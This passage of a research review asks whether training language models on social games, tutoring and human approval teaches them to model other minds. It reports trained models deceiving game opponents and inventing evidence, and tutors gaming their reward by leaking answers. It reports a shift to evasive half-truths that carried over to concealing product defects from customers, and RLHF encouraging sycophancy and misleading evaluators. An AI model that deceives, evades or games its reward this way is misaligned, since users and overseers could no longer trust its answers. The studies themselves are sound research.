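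*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) included a game specifically to develop theory of mind. It trained another small Qwen3 model by self-play on tic-tac-toe, the three-card poker and a miniature version of Hanabi, then tested it on harder games of the same kinds. A model trained on all three improved by 28.7% on a more complex poker game and by 22.9% on a larger version of Hanabi. In the Hanabi test, however, the model played with copies of itself, so that gain could come from private conventions.

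Tic-tac-toe again served as a useful control. Training on it alone also improved the model's play in miniature Hanabi, and raised its average on math and science tests from 60.7 to 63.5, compared with 62.1 after Hanabi training. Yuan, Xu and colleagues also had several copies of a model answer questions together. Models trained on competitive games did best when the copies debated, while the model trained on Hanabi did best when they cooperated. This is harder to explain by better reasoning alone. The models may have learned something about dealing with others, or they may only have picked up a habit of challenging answers or building on them.

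## What do games of hidden roles teach about detecting and practising deception?

In a hidden-role game, a small team knows everyone's role and the other players have to find out. The small team wins by misleading the others, who win by working out whom to trust and agreeing on it. A player who ignores what others know will usually struggle, whereas a bargaining model can do well just by holding out for what it values. Researchers can also measure separately how well a player reads others, which matters most for finding the hidden players, and how well it influences them, which matters most for staying hidden.

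The best-known example is Werewolf. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which two werewolves play against four villagers. Every night the werewolves kill someone, and a villager called the Seer learns whether one player is a werewolf. Another villager, the Witch, can save one victim and poison one player during the game. Every day the survivors speak in turn and vote to execute someone. The villagers win when both werewolves are dead, and the werewolves win when they equal or outnumber the villagers.

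In Avalon, players propose teams for up to five missions and vote on them, and the members of an approved team secretly support or sabotage the mission. No one is eliminated during the missions. The good side needs three successes and the evil side three failures. One good player, Merlin, knows who is evil but has to hide it, because an evil player called the Assassin can still win the game for the evil side at the end by identifying Merlin.

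Some of this detective work requires no insight into minds. Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, give an example with five players, two of them evil. Alice and Bob's mission fails, and so does Carol and Dave's. Each pair must include one evil player, so Eve is good. The researchers trained a small network to estimate roles from the teams, votes and mission results of over 100,000 games, without any of the conversation. A language model handled the conversation and adjusted the estimates slightly based on what players said. The combined agent won 67% of its games in a study with human players. A model that gets better at naming roles may therefore have improved at making deductions from the game record rather than at reasoning about other players' minds.

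### Listening and speaking in *Among Us*

Sarkar and colleagues trained the two skills separately. After every message, a crewmate guesses who the imposter is, and training reduces

listening loss = −log(probability the crewmate gives to the true imposter)

The loss is 1.61 if the crewmate gives the true imposter a probability of 0.20, and 0.69 if it gives 0.50. Crewmates learn to speak through a belief-based reward, which is the rise in the total probability that crewmates give to the true imposter.

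The model had only 1.5 billion parameters. Before training, its accuracy at identifying the imposter was 0.20, about the same as guessing among five players, and listening practice alone raised it to 0.62. Crewmates trained only on the game's own reward, for winning and completing tasks, won more games than untrained ones but remained poor at identifying the imposter. When the researchers started this training from a model that had already learned to listen, it soon lost the skill and voted for everyone with equal probability. Adding listening practice to the game reward greatly increased the win rate. Adding the speaking reward as well increased it a little more, to about twice the rate with the game reward alone.

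The belief-based reward therefore contributed less than direct practice at inference. Crewmates often shared their suspicions without being rewarded for it, and discussion began to help once their listeners could use these remarks.

The trained crewmates often accused the imposter by name and mentioned what they had seen, such as a player leaving the room where the body was. They also made up evidence. A message is rewarded for moving others towards the true imposter, even if its content is false, so a crewmate with the right suspect can earn the reward by inventing a sighting. Wei and colleagues' prosecutors learned a similar habit, but here it appeared on the side trying to find the truth.

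Imposters trained on the opposite reward learned to imitate crewmates' messages and accuse someone else. Crewmates who hadn't witnessed the murder sometimes believed them. After each side had trained for several rounds against earlier versions of the other, the crewmates still won 51% to 56% of games.

Training all the crewmates together sometimes produced a private convention like those in Hanabi. The crewmates said nothing and voted out whoever spoke, since only the imposter did. This won nearly every game at first, but it would fail against an imposter that knew about it or with a crewmate that didn't. A team of copies can therefore win almost every game without any of them being able to tell when an imposter is lying. Sarkar and colleagues prevented the convention by not updating one of the crewmates during training.

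### Rewards for winning alone

Zhang and colleagues tested outcome rewards in six games. The learner controlled one player, whose role changed from game to game, and fixed language models controlled the rest. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked near 0.88 but ended near 0.38. In Avalon, it rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 but averaged only 0.25 over the whole run. In One Night Werewolf, a shorter game with a single vote, it ended close to where it started. The best result, about 0.63, came from Secret Hitler, where elections and the policies players pass provide clearer evidence about their teams. These scores come from the training games, so some of the swings may reflect luck, including which roles the learner drew.

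When the researchers trained separate models on four fixed Avalon roles, only the Assassin improved clearly and steadily. It was still rewarded only for winning, but winning often depended on a single inference about who Merlin was. The trained Assassin wrote less and less during the missions, often just agreeing briefly with the others, and concentrated its effort on the final guess.

This fits the idea that a reward teaches social reading when it depends directly on that skill. It's less clear how general the Assassin's skill was. Fixed models played Merlin, so the Assassin could have learned those models' particular tells, such as objecting too confidently to teams with evil members. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this Assassin with unfamiliar Merlins.

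### Rewards for reading and for steering

Zhang and colleagues got much more consistent results with inference rewards. The table shows how accurately models identified the hidden teams early and late in training.

| Model | Avalon, early | Avalon, late | Werewolf, early | Werewolf, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
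| Qwen3-4B | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

The Avalon scores are less impressive than they look, because if two of five players are evil, calling every player good is right 60% of the time.

How the models used new information is better evidence. At the start of training, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in Avalon fell as the game went on, from 0.58 at the first mission to 0.48 at the second and 0.41 at the third. By the end of training, the figures were 0.71, 0.85 and 0.80. The model had learned to use evidence that had previously made it less accurate. But much of that evidence consists of votes and mission results, which Rahimirad and colleagues' network could interpret without reading any conversation. Researchers could remove the conversation from the transcripts to test whether the trained model relies on it. If the model did just as well, it would have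 learned to reason about the record of the game more than about what players meant.

Zhang and colleagues also rewarded models for steering votes. In one experiment, the model played the Minion in One Night Werewolf. The Minion knows who the werewolf is and wants the others to vote for someone else. The model chose a target and received a higher reward when other players voted for that person. From the first 20 training steps to the last 20, the share of votes for the target rose by between 2.1 and 28.7 percentage points, depending on the model. In four runs with the same model, the increase ranged from 7.0 to 26.3 points. A Minion could raise this score without persuading anyone, by picking a target whom the others already suspected.

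The Avalon version controls for this. The other players vote on a proposed team, read one message from the trained model and vote again, so the researchers can see what the message changed. All five models got better at getting the group decision they wanted, by 10.6 to 21.3 points. Other players also shifted towards the intended vote after reading the message. These results could still come from phrases that work on most language models, because the experiment didn't test whether the messages suited the particular players who read them.

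Trying to influence other players can backfire when a player misjudges their roles, because a villager who persuades the group to execute the wrong person does more harm than one who is ignored. Before any training, Zhang and colleagues asked models playing the villagers to state their beliefs about roles, to plan how to influence others, or to do both. Qwen3-4B won 21% of games with neither instruction, 30% when it only stated its beliefs, 12% when it only planned its influence and 34% when it did both.

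### Training the whole side together

In Zhang and colleagues' last experiment, their model controlled all the good players. It was rewarded for reading other players, influencing them, and bringing about useful events such as voting out a werewolf. It was penalised for invalid answers and for revealing secrets against the rules. In nine-player Werewolf, training raised its win rate from about 10% to 95% or more. The trained model then played the villagers in 100 games against each of nine other models, which played the werewolves, and won between 72% and 96% of games depending on the opponent. It did worst against Kimi-K2.5, whose werewolves it also had the most trouble identifying.

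These win rates are high, but they don't show how much the social rewards contributed. Villagers win by eliminating werewolves, so a reward for voting one out is close to a reward for winning. Zhang and colleagues say that rewarding wins directly gave an unstable signal in preliminary runs, but they don't report how those runs ended. They also don't report how often the untrained model would have beaten the nine opponents.

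The villagers were also all copies of one model. Copies can agree easily, and they may recognise a werewolf partly because it sounds different, much as the silent crewmates recognised anyone who spoke. Late in training, the villagers' win rate kept rising even when their guesses about roles became less reliable, so better coordination probably explains part of the gain. Replacing one villager with a different model, as Sarkar and colleagues did with a crewmate, would show how much of the gain coordination explains.

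Raters who didn't know which model they were judging also preferred the trained villagers. On a five-point scale, the average rating rose from 1.35 to 2.25 for social reading and from 1.43 to 2.52 for overall value. Zhang and colleagues describe the raters as people, but they also mention an evaluator from the same model family as one of the opponents, so a language model may have supplied some of the ratings.

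### Outcome rewards after a warm start

A month later, He and colleagues got much better results by rewarding a model for winning. They first fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on turns from 292 games that stronger models had won. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for wins in three games: Werewolf; Undercover, in which two players unknowingly receive a different secret word from the others; and Insider, in which one player secretly knows the word that the group is trying to guess. The model controlled one player, with frozen copies of the fine-tuned model as teammates and Google's Gemma-3-27B playing the other side.

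The researchers tested the model on these games and on three new ones. In Spyfall, a spy pretends to know a secret location. Resistance is similar to Avalon but simpler, and Chameleon is a game of clues. The table shows the percentage of games won against Gemma.

| Training | Practised games | New games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | 38.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 56.7 | 39.7 |
| Fine-tuning and 180 steps of reinforcement learning | 81.1 | 54.4 |
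| Fine-tuning and 240 steps of reinforcement learning | 85.6 | 44.7 |

Imitating winners helped only on the practised games, whereas the reward also helped on new ones. Better formatting doesn't explain this, because the share of invalid actions in the new games rose from 0.6% to 5.9%. But sixty more steps of training removed about two-thirds of the gain, and He and colleagues had chosen the 180-step version for its results on the new games. When they repeated the whole run, the score on new games reached 51.4% after 60 steps but was only 38.1% after 180. Ten runs that used less compute averaged 45.8%, about six points above fine-tuning alone, so six points is a better estimate than 15 of this training's gain on new games.

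Much of the instability came from two roles. Between steps 180 and 240, the model's wins as the Resistance spies fell from 52 to 27 out of 60, and its wins as the Chameleon fell from 58 to 40. Together, these drops are larger than the net decline on new games. The spies sabotaged 98% of their missions at step 180, compared with 64% after fine-tuning and 60% at step 240. Always sabotaging is a good rule for a spy against this opponent, and the spy can follow it without thinking about anyone's beliefs.

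When playing for the majority, the model mostly learned to coordinate. In Werewolf, the share of rounds in which all the villagers voted for the same player rose from 35% to 64%, and Seers more often revealed what they had learned. Players also copied each other. In one game the Seer said that two players were targeting Shirley, and the other villagers, including Shirley, repeated this almost word for word and then voted out a werewolf. Agreeing with the Seer is an effective rule, though a werewolf that falsely claimed to be the Seer might exploit it.

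Chameleon tests mentalizing more directly. Four Citizens know which of 16 words is secret, but the Chameleon doesn't. Everyone gives a one-word clue, and then the group votes on who the Chameleon is. A Chameleon who is caught can still win by naming the word, so Citizens need clues that other Citizens will recognise but that won't give the word away. Citizens gave the secret word itself as their clue 5% of the time after fine-tuning and 20% of the time after 180 steps of reinforcement learning. The rate also rose in all ten runs that used less compute. The model may have learned to share information openly, which helps villagers, and kept doing so in Chameleon, where it helps the opponent. In Spyfall, however, players became less likely to reveal the location, so the problem didn't appear in every new game.

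Stronger models also have difficulty with this. In *SOCIALGYM*, the collection of 22 games used in this training, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) found that GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never gave the word as a clue, but said it while discussing the clues in 70% and 96% of games, respectively. When the word had been said, a caught Chameleon guessed it correctly 63% of the time, compared with 15% when it hadn't. The instructions didn't warn the Citizens that the Chameleon would read the discussion, although it was taking part. Across the ten models tested, those that kept secrets better in Chameleon and Spyfall also tended to score higher on FANToM's questions about who knows what.

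### Why winning was a better teacher in one study

The two studies appear to contradict each other about outcome rewards, but He and colleagues' model had several advantages. One was a warm start from fine-tuning, which gave the model reasonable play to improve on and accounts for about half of its total gain on the practised games.

The teammates probably mattered too. A correct accusation wins a game only if enough others act on it. He, Zhou and Sap found that small untrained models often vote no better than chance, and that Qwen3-1.7B, playing a villager, cast 16% of its votes for a werewolf when random voting would give 43%. With teammates like these, a learner would often lose even after accusing the right player. He, Zhou and Sap had their learner play alongside fine-tuned models, which were more likely to vote sensibly.

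A shortage of wins is a less convincing explanation. Zhang and colleagues' model won 23% of its games early in Avalon training. At that rate, a group of eight games will include at least one win and one loss about 88% of the time, so most groups would give the model something to learn from. But a win that depends mainly on other players can reinforce the wrong moves.

The measurements also differ. Zhang and colleagues report the reward of one learner among fixed models. In the tests by He and colleagues, the trained model played every member of a team, so its improvement counted several times. The opponent in those tests was always the same Gemma model. He and colleagues also report their best version, whereas Zhang and colleagues describe whole training runs. Neither study varies these features one at a time. A useful experiment would train the same model with and without fine-tuning, and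 with random and sensible teammates, while keeping the reward and the tests fixed.

He and colleagues compared ways of filling the seats. When the learner controlled its whole team during training, it did as well on practised games but won only about 47% of new ones. Self-play, with the learner on both sides, reached 68.6% on practised games after 40 steps without any exposure to Gemma. Performance collapsed near step 90, when the model began writing until it hit the length limit, and restarting the run didn't help. In the simpler games of SPIRAL, self-play had improved general reasoning more than training against a fixed opponent did. But in games with several players and free conversation, frozen partners seem important for keeping the learner's messages useful to others.

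### Catching liars and lying

He and colleagues also tested the model against Qwen3.8-27B, an opponent it had never played against. The table shows the win percentage across all six games for the majority side, which has to find the hidden players, and for the hidden side.

| Side | Opponent | Untrained | Fine-tuned | 180 steps | 240 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Gemma (used in training) | 26.1 | 44.4 | 61.1 | 66.4 |
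| Majority | Qwen3.8 (new) | 30.8 | 40.8 | 57.2 | 54.2 |
| Hidden | Gemma (used in training) | 45.8 | 51.9 | 74.4 | 63.9 |
| Hidden | Qwen3.8 (new) | 26.7 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 35.6 |

On the majority side, 180 steps of reinforcement learning against Gemma added nearly as many points against a new opponent, Qwen3.8, as against Gemma. On the hidden side, the training added 22.5 points against Gemma and nothing against Qwen3.8, so the model had learned to fool Gemma rather than to deceive in general. Fine-tuning had improved its deception against both opponents, which shows there was room for improvement against Qwen3.8.

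We would expect this from the value of information when a learner has only one opponent, since whatever fools Gemma once will probably fool it again. Detecting deception relies more on evidence that the game's rules produce, such as the Seer's inspections, which is equally good whoever the werewolves are.

The asymmetry may also arise because the majority side improved largely by coordinating, and in the tests all its members were copies of the trained model. Team members can still coordinate when the opponent changes, while a deceiver's success always depends on the opponent. The share of votes that the majority cast for hidden players also rose against nine other models, so the improvement wasn't specific to Gemma. But these tests also used teams of copies, and the trained villagers' advantage might shrink if they played alongside unfamiliar ones. The result on deception comes from only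 one new opponent and one training run.

Even without this training, a model can be better at one of the two skills than the other. In Resistance, He, Zhou and Sap ranked GPT-5-mini first of ten models on the loyal side but only average as a spy, while Qwen2.5-3B was last on the loyal side and about average as a spy. In *WOLF* (2025), a Werewolf test, werewolves made deceptive statements in 31% of their turns, and other players' judgments about deception were right only 52% of the time. Being good at one skill is therefore weak evidence of being good at the other, which counts against the idea that both come from a single ability to model minds.

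Rewards can produce deception that works more widely. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *The Stackelberg Speaker*, trained a small model to rewrite players' messages. Before each message, a language model lists three replies that the speaker would like from the next player and three that it wouldn't. The reward is

reward = sum of log-probabilities of the wanted replies − sum of log-probabilities of the unwanted replies

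A werewolf might want the next player to say "I suspect Dana too" rather than "Why are you so quick to blame Dana?" A frozen Qwen model estimates how likely each reply is. GRPO compares several messages written for the same moment, so the value from before the message cancels out even though the formula doesn't subtract it.

In the test games, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote the players' original messages and replies. The rewriter raised the evil side's win rate in Avalon from 16.0% to 30.9% with a basic agent and from 27.0% to 35.2% with a stronger one. The good side gained at most 2.6 percentage points. So a rewriter trained to influence Qwen's predicted replies also helped to deceive players based on Gemini.

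The training differed from He and colleagues' in ways that might explain this. The reward for each message depended on its likely effect on the next player, and the practice games mixed players based on GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude. Since Gemini was one of the three, the test didn't involve an entirely new kind of player. The rewriter also had less to learn, because a capable model had already decided what to say. In One Night Werewolf, the rewriter didn't help the basic agent's werewolves.

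### From falsehoods to half-truths

The training by He and colleagues also changed how the hidden players lied. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled the players' statements without being told which version of the model had made them. From fine-tuning to step 240, the share of statements that accused a player the speaker knew to be innocent rose from 22% to 40%. Excluding the game Undercover, the share containing a claim the speaker knew to be false fell from 13% to 7%. Other players can check a claim about a past vote against the record, but they can't easily disprove an accusation like "Robert's behaviour is suspicious".

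A similar change appeared outside the games, in a test from *AI-LieDar* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). The test gives a model a goal that conflicts with honesty, such as selling a product with a known defect, and a simulated customer asks about the product. The model is truthful if it reveals everything relevant. It tells a partial lie if it conceals the problem or answers vaguely, and a falsification if it contradicts what it knows. The table shows the percentage of 290 such conversations in which He and colleagues' model behaved in each way.

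| Training | Truthful | Partial lie | Falsification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 22.4 | 62.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 26.2 | 27.2 | 46.6 |
| 180 steps of reinforcement learning | 20.8 | 39.1 | 40.1 |
| 240 steps of reinforcement learning | 23.9 | 45.3 | 30.8 |

Reinforcement learning replaced outright falsehoods with evasion but left the model about as truthful as it was after fine-tuning. Part of the increase in partial lies could come from silence, because the trained model did nothing on about 4% of its turns, up from 0.1% before. A language model also judged the answers. Su and colleagues' original judge agreed with the majority of human raters 85% of the time, but He and colleagues used a different judge.

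The shift carried over from games to sales conversations, which differ more from hidden-role games than those games differ from one another. It is more worrying than the failure to fool a new opponent might suggest, because a customer may find an evasive answer harder to catch than a false one. But a model could learn to evade without considering what anyone believes, if claims that others can disprove tend to lose games and vague accusations don't. Researchers could test this by varying what the customer can check. A model that tracks the customer's knowledge would evade questions about a defect the customer could look up and lie more freely about one the customer couldn't, while a model with only a habit of vagueness would answer both in the same way.

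## Does rewarding successful teaching produce a model of the learner?

Teachers, like persuaders, earn their reward by changing what someone believes, but the new belief has to be correct. This removes much of the incentive to deceive. Modeling the student's mind should also be useful, because a teacher who knows what a student has misunderstood can correct that mistake directly. But a teacher might also succeed without such a model, by giving explanations that almost any student could follow.

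### Explaining a known answer

Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model at the Japanese company Sakana AI to explain solutions it already has. The teacher receives a math or coding problem together with its solution and writes out the reasoning that connects them. A frozen student model then reads the explanation, and the teacher's reward is

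reward = L − 3G

L is the average log-probability that the student gives to the words of the solution after reading the explanation. If that probability is 0.8 for every word, L is −0.22, and if it is 0.2, L is −1.61. G measures how surprising the explanation is to the student. At each word, it compares the next-word probabilities of the teacher, which is given the solution, and the student, which isn't. Both terms also give a little extra weight to the worst single word, so that a long explanation doesn't mask one large leap. A teacher that writes "so the answer is 7" without deriving it raises L, but it also raises G, because a student without the solution gives the 7 a low probability.

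Without G, the teacher learned to copy out the solution. Students fine-tuned on these copies averaged 34.1% on three tests of math and science, below the 39.2% they scored without fine-tuning. Students fine-tuned on the output of the teacher trained with the full reward averaged 49.5%, compared with 46.6% for students fine-tuned on edited reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model.

The explanations also worked for other students and tasks. A student with 32 billion parameters reached 73.2% with these explanations, compared with 71.5% with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The teacher also explained solutions to a number puzzle it had not been trained on, and its students did better than models trained on the puzzle by reinforcement learning.

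The second term of the reward may not require mentalizing, even though the teacher has to set aside information the student lacks. The teacher and the student both started as the same Qwen model, so the teacher could satisfy this term by writing what it would have written without the solution. It also never sees anything the student writes, so it can't tell one student from another. When Cetin and colleagues computed the reward with a differently fine-tuned Qwen student, the values hardly changed. This suggests that the teacher writes clearly for an average reader. Much of this skill existed before the reinforcement learning. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 explanations that the teacher wrote at that stage gave students 90% of the benefit of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

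### Tutors that give away the answer

A tutor in a conversation can see the student's attempts and respond to them. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a Qwen2.5 tutor on conversations with a frozen Llama 3.1 student. After each conversation the student tries the problem eight times, and judge models check whether the tutor guided the student or gave the solution away. The reward is

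reward = share of attempts that are correct − λ if any judge objects

Suppose a student gets 6 of 8 attempts right when the tutor states the answer, and 3 of 8 when the tutor only asks questions. With λ = 0, the tutor's reward is 0.75 for stating the answer and 0.375 for only asking questions. With λ = 0.75, the reward for stating the answer falls to 0.

The table shows the rise in the student's success in percentage points and the percentage of conversations in which the tutor leaked the solution. The last three columns come from a separate benchmark and show, on scales from 0 to 1, how well the tutor located and corrected students' mistakes and how often an automatic scorer rated its guidance above a human teacher's.

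| Training | Rise in success | Leaks | Locating mistakes | Correcting mistakes | Preferred to teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 29.3 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| Reward, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Reward, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Reward, λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.9 | 36.0 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.64 |

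When rewarded only for the student's success, the tutor learned to give away the answer in nearly nine conversations out of ten. The penalty stopped most of this and made the tutor's messages more like good teaching, but the tutor became no better at finding where a student had gone wrong. Supervised fine-tuning on conversations the judges had accepted improved that skill more. The tutor might still respond well to mistakes that it can't name when asked, but these scores provide no evidence that it learned to diagnose them.

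Part of the problem is that the student takes its final test with the tutor's words still in front of it. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, therefore test the student on a new variant of the problem and hide everything the tutor wrote, leaving only the student's own messages. Their reward for an improvement is

reward = (success after − success before) / (1 − success before)

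If the student solves the variant 25% of the time before the conversation and 40% after it, the tutor's reward is 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20, reduced if it uses too many words. A tutor that states something false or hands over the solution gets a fixed penalty instead.

Even this test still rewards a tutor for telling the student the solution, because the student gains about as much from copying a solution into its own messages as from working one out. When the researchers removed the penalties, a four-billion-parameter tutor handed over the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% with the penalties. The student's gain was almost the same, at 0.23 without the penalties and 0.25 with them.

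With the full reward, the largest tutor (27 billion parameters) asked the student to justify a step in 21.8% of its moves, up from 9.0%, and gave explanations in 3.9%, down from 18.5%. These changes carried over when Gemini 3.7 Flash played the student. With that student, an independent judge's score for the tutor's well-placed support rose from 0.60 to 0.96.

A human tutor might ask a student to justify a step to uncover a misconception. Here, asking also helps the tutor earn its reward simply because only the student's own words carry over to the test. A tutor could earn that reward by asking "Why?" at every turn and ignoring the replies. On the benchmark that the earlier study used, training again improved the tutors' teaching style but only maintained their accuracy at diagnosing mistakes.

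### Is a diagnosis worth anything to the tutor?

The simulated students may be the reason. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) had models play students whose wrong answers came from particular misconceptions. One student might compute 82 − 25 as 63 by always taking the smaller digit from the larger. Another might get 67 by borrowing a ten and forgetting to reduce the 8. The researchers gave each student feedback on its own misconception or on a different one, or told it only that its answer was wrong.

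Llama 3.1 8B, which plays the student in both tutoring studies, corrected its arithmetic answer 73% of the time after feedback on the right misconception, 68% after feedback on the wrong one and 59% after being told only that it had made a mistake. For Qwen3-4B the figures were 94%, 93% and 92%. These students mostly solve the problem again whenever they are told they made a mistake, so a tutor gains little by knowing why they made it. In the tutoring studies the student's errors were its own failures at hard problems, which may be harder to correct than errors it was told to make. But if both kinds of error respond similarly to feedback, the reward gives a tutor little reason to learn to diagnose them.

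Ambati, Srivastava and Chaturvedi (2026), in *AdaTutor*, used more varied students. Some lacked a piece of knowledge, some held a false belief such as "twice as many means two more", and some had both problems. A separate record of what each student knew kept the student from dropping a misconception too easily. At every turn the tutor wrote six replies in different styles, such as a hint or a worked example, and ten attempts by the student showed which reply helped most. The researchers then fine-tuned the tutor on the most helpful replies, which is supervised training on examples selected by an outcome reward.

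After five turns, the tutor's students had solved 72.7% of GSM8K, a set of school math problems, compared with 66.4% for a tutor that always gave worked examples. Knowing a student's type would not have helped in choosing a fixed style, because the same style was best for all three types (worked examples in math, and contrasting the mistake with correct reasoning in science). The student's latest reply mattered much more. A tutor that saw only that reply reached 72.4% on GSM8K, while one trained without seeing the conversation reached 50.6%.

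This is the best evidence that a tutor trained on outcomes responds to the individual student, but it doesn't show that the tutor infers beliefs. The tutor has the correct solution and can look for the first line of the student's reply that departs from it, and students often state their misconception openly. On science questions, the tutor did slightly better without the conversation (66.7%) than with it (63.9%). Its skill also didn't transfer between subjects. Tutors trained on math scored 49% to 51% on science, about the same as an untrained model that chose among the six styles. A tutor that had learned to read students in general should have done better.

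A stricter test would take two students who make different mistakes on the same problem, such as the two subtraction errors, and give each the message the tutor wrote for the other. This is similar to the mismatched-argument test for persuaders. Four-year-olds in the task with the red blocks already matched their evidence to the learner's mistake.

The test needs students who respond selectively, and Do and colleagues show that this is possible: supervised fine-tuning widened the gap between the right feedback and the other two kinds by as much as 0.56. Training with such students would also reward diagnosis. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning based AI tutor for Socratic Interdisciplinary Instruction* (2025) takes a step toward this by using a mixed population of simulated students, each with its own list of misconceptions. The results might still not hold for real students, since *StudentSim*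 (2026) notes that simulated students differ systematically from real ones in how often they succeed and which errors they make.

### Following a listener's eyes

A reward can also track understanding word by word. Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, trained a model to describe an object in a picture so that a listener can find it. They first used about 17,000 eye-tracking recordings to train a second model to predict where a person would look after each word. One of their four rewards gives every word credit for moving the predicted gaze closer to the object:

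reward for a word = (distance before − distance after) / distance at the start

If the gaze starts 400 pixels from the target, "man" brings it to 300 pixels away, and "pink" brings it onto the target, then "man" earns 0.25 and "pink" earns 0.75. Another reward credits the whole description if the gaze lands on the target at any point. The table shows the results with human listeners.

| Speaker | Objects found (%) | Words |
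|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.2 | 15.4 |
| Gaze reaches the object | 80.0 | 9.5 |
| Gaze moves closer | 75.5 | 4.0 |
| Moves closer, listener not trained on gaze | 73.9 | 4.4 |
| Final success only | 86.0 | 18.1 |
| Human speaker | 92.5 | 3.4 |

The outcome reward produced the most successful model, but its descriptions were long, much as persuaders did well by stating many facts. The gaze rewards taught the model which words people didn't need. The two speakers trained with the "moves closer" reward did about equally well with a machine listener, but the one trained on human-like gaze did slightly better with people, so a more realistic training partner seems to help.

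However, the speaker has only one estimated listener, and it finishes its description without seeing how anyone reacts. It can learn how people in general search a picture, but not what a particular person knows. Researchers could add listeners who are colour-blind, or who know the people in the picture by name. Given some clue about which kind of listener it had, a speaker that modelled its listener would stop saying "pink shirt" to colour-blind listeners and start using names with those who know the names.

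### From understanding to seeming convincing

The formulas for rewarding a teacher and a persuader are nearly the same. Both reward raising the probability that a listener assigns to some answer, and the teacher's version rewards understanding only because the trainer has chosen the correct answer as the target.

Gambashidze, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*, trained a model to predict which of two images people prefer and to write out its reasoning. A frozen observer reads the reasoning without the conclusion and gives a probability p to the correct image. The model's reward is the sum of half a point for a correct answer, half of any amount by which p exceeds 0.5, and one point for correct formatting. On images from newer generators, accuracy was 76% with the observer and 72% without it, and the share of answers that contradicted the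 model's reasoning fell from 10.1% to 8.3%. On the older test set, accuracy barely changed, from 67.2% to 67.4%.

Gambashidze and colleagues say they aim for explanations that convince an independent judge. Rewarding this is fairly safe while p refers to the correct image, since an argument for the wrong one gets no reward. But a bad argument for the right image still gets the reward if the observer accepts it. Sarkar and colleagues' crewmates similarly invented sightings of the true imposter. Macina and colleagues penalise false statements for this reason. When they removed both penalties, a judge's rating of the tutor's factual accuracy fell from 4.19 to 3.43 out of 5.

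In an earlier experiment, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues deliberately rewarded some models for misleading others. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes how they trained small "verifier" models to judge whether solutions were correct, "helpful" provers to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and "sneaky" provers to write incorrect ones that would fool it. As the provers' training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful solutions and less accurate at checking the sneaky ones. What the provers learned from convincing a small model therefore also worked on people, for both correct and incorrect solutions. Neither kind of prover needed to model a particular reader to have this effect.

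The researchers created the sneaky provers deliberately, by asking for solutions they knew were wrong. A trainer without an answer key could produce something similar by accident. If the trainer can measure only how confident a student feels, or whether it says it has understood, a fluent explanation gets the same reward whether the answer is right or wrong. Testing the student on new problems guards against this, but only where someone can mark the test. Nobody can do that for much of what people ask a chatbot, so the trainer has to rely on whether the person liked the answer.

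## Does training on human approval reward changing people's beliefs?

A person who approves of a chatbot's answer believes the answer is good. A model can earn more approval by improving its answers or by changing what people believe about them. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, and raters accept 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The approval rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. If the model gets better at the task, so that 70% of its answers are correct, approval rises to 0.75. If it instead gets better at defending wrong answers, so that raters accept 65% of them, approval rises to 0.80.

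Human approval is partly a belief-based reward, although the trainer doesn't set out to measure beliefs. Unlike rewards for persuasion, it can also reward a model for leaving a belief unchanged. For example, someone who is sure that a bad business plan is brilliant may approve of an answer that agrees. Researchers call such agreement sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

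What a model can learn also depends on who approves its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot trains on those predictions. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that the chatbot usually has no information about the rater, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. With feedback from users, such as a thumbs-up, the person who judges the answer also wrote the question. Working out what this person will accept can then earn the chatbot more reward, and the question gives it some evidence to work from.

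### Convincing evaluators of wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether a common form of RLHF makes models more misleading. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice. They used two reward models for this task, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and a more general one trained on people's comparisons of chatbots' answers on the website Chatbot Arena. They trained another seven-billion-parameter model to write programs, rewarding it for passing the two simplest of a set of tests because human evaluators also relied on simple tests.

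People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and earned more for correct judgments. The table shows how many percentage points their approval rose and what percentage of wrong outputs they accepted.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
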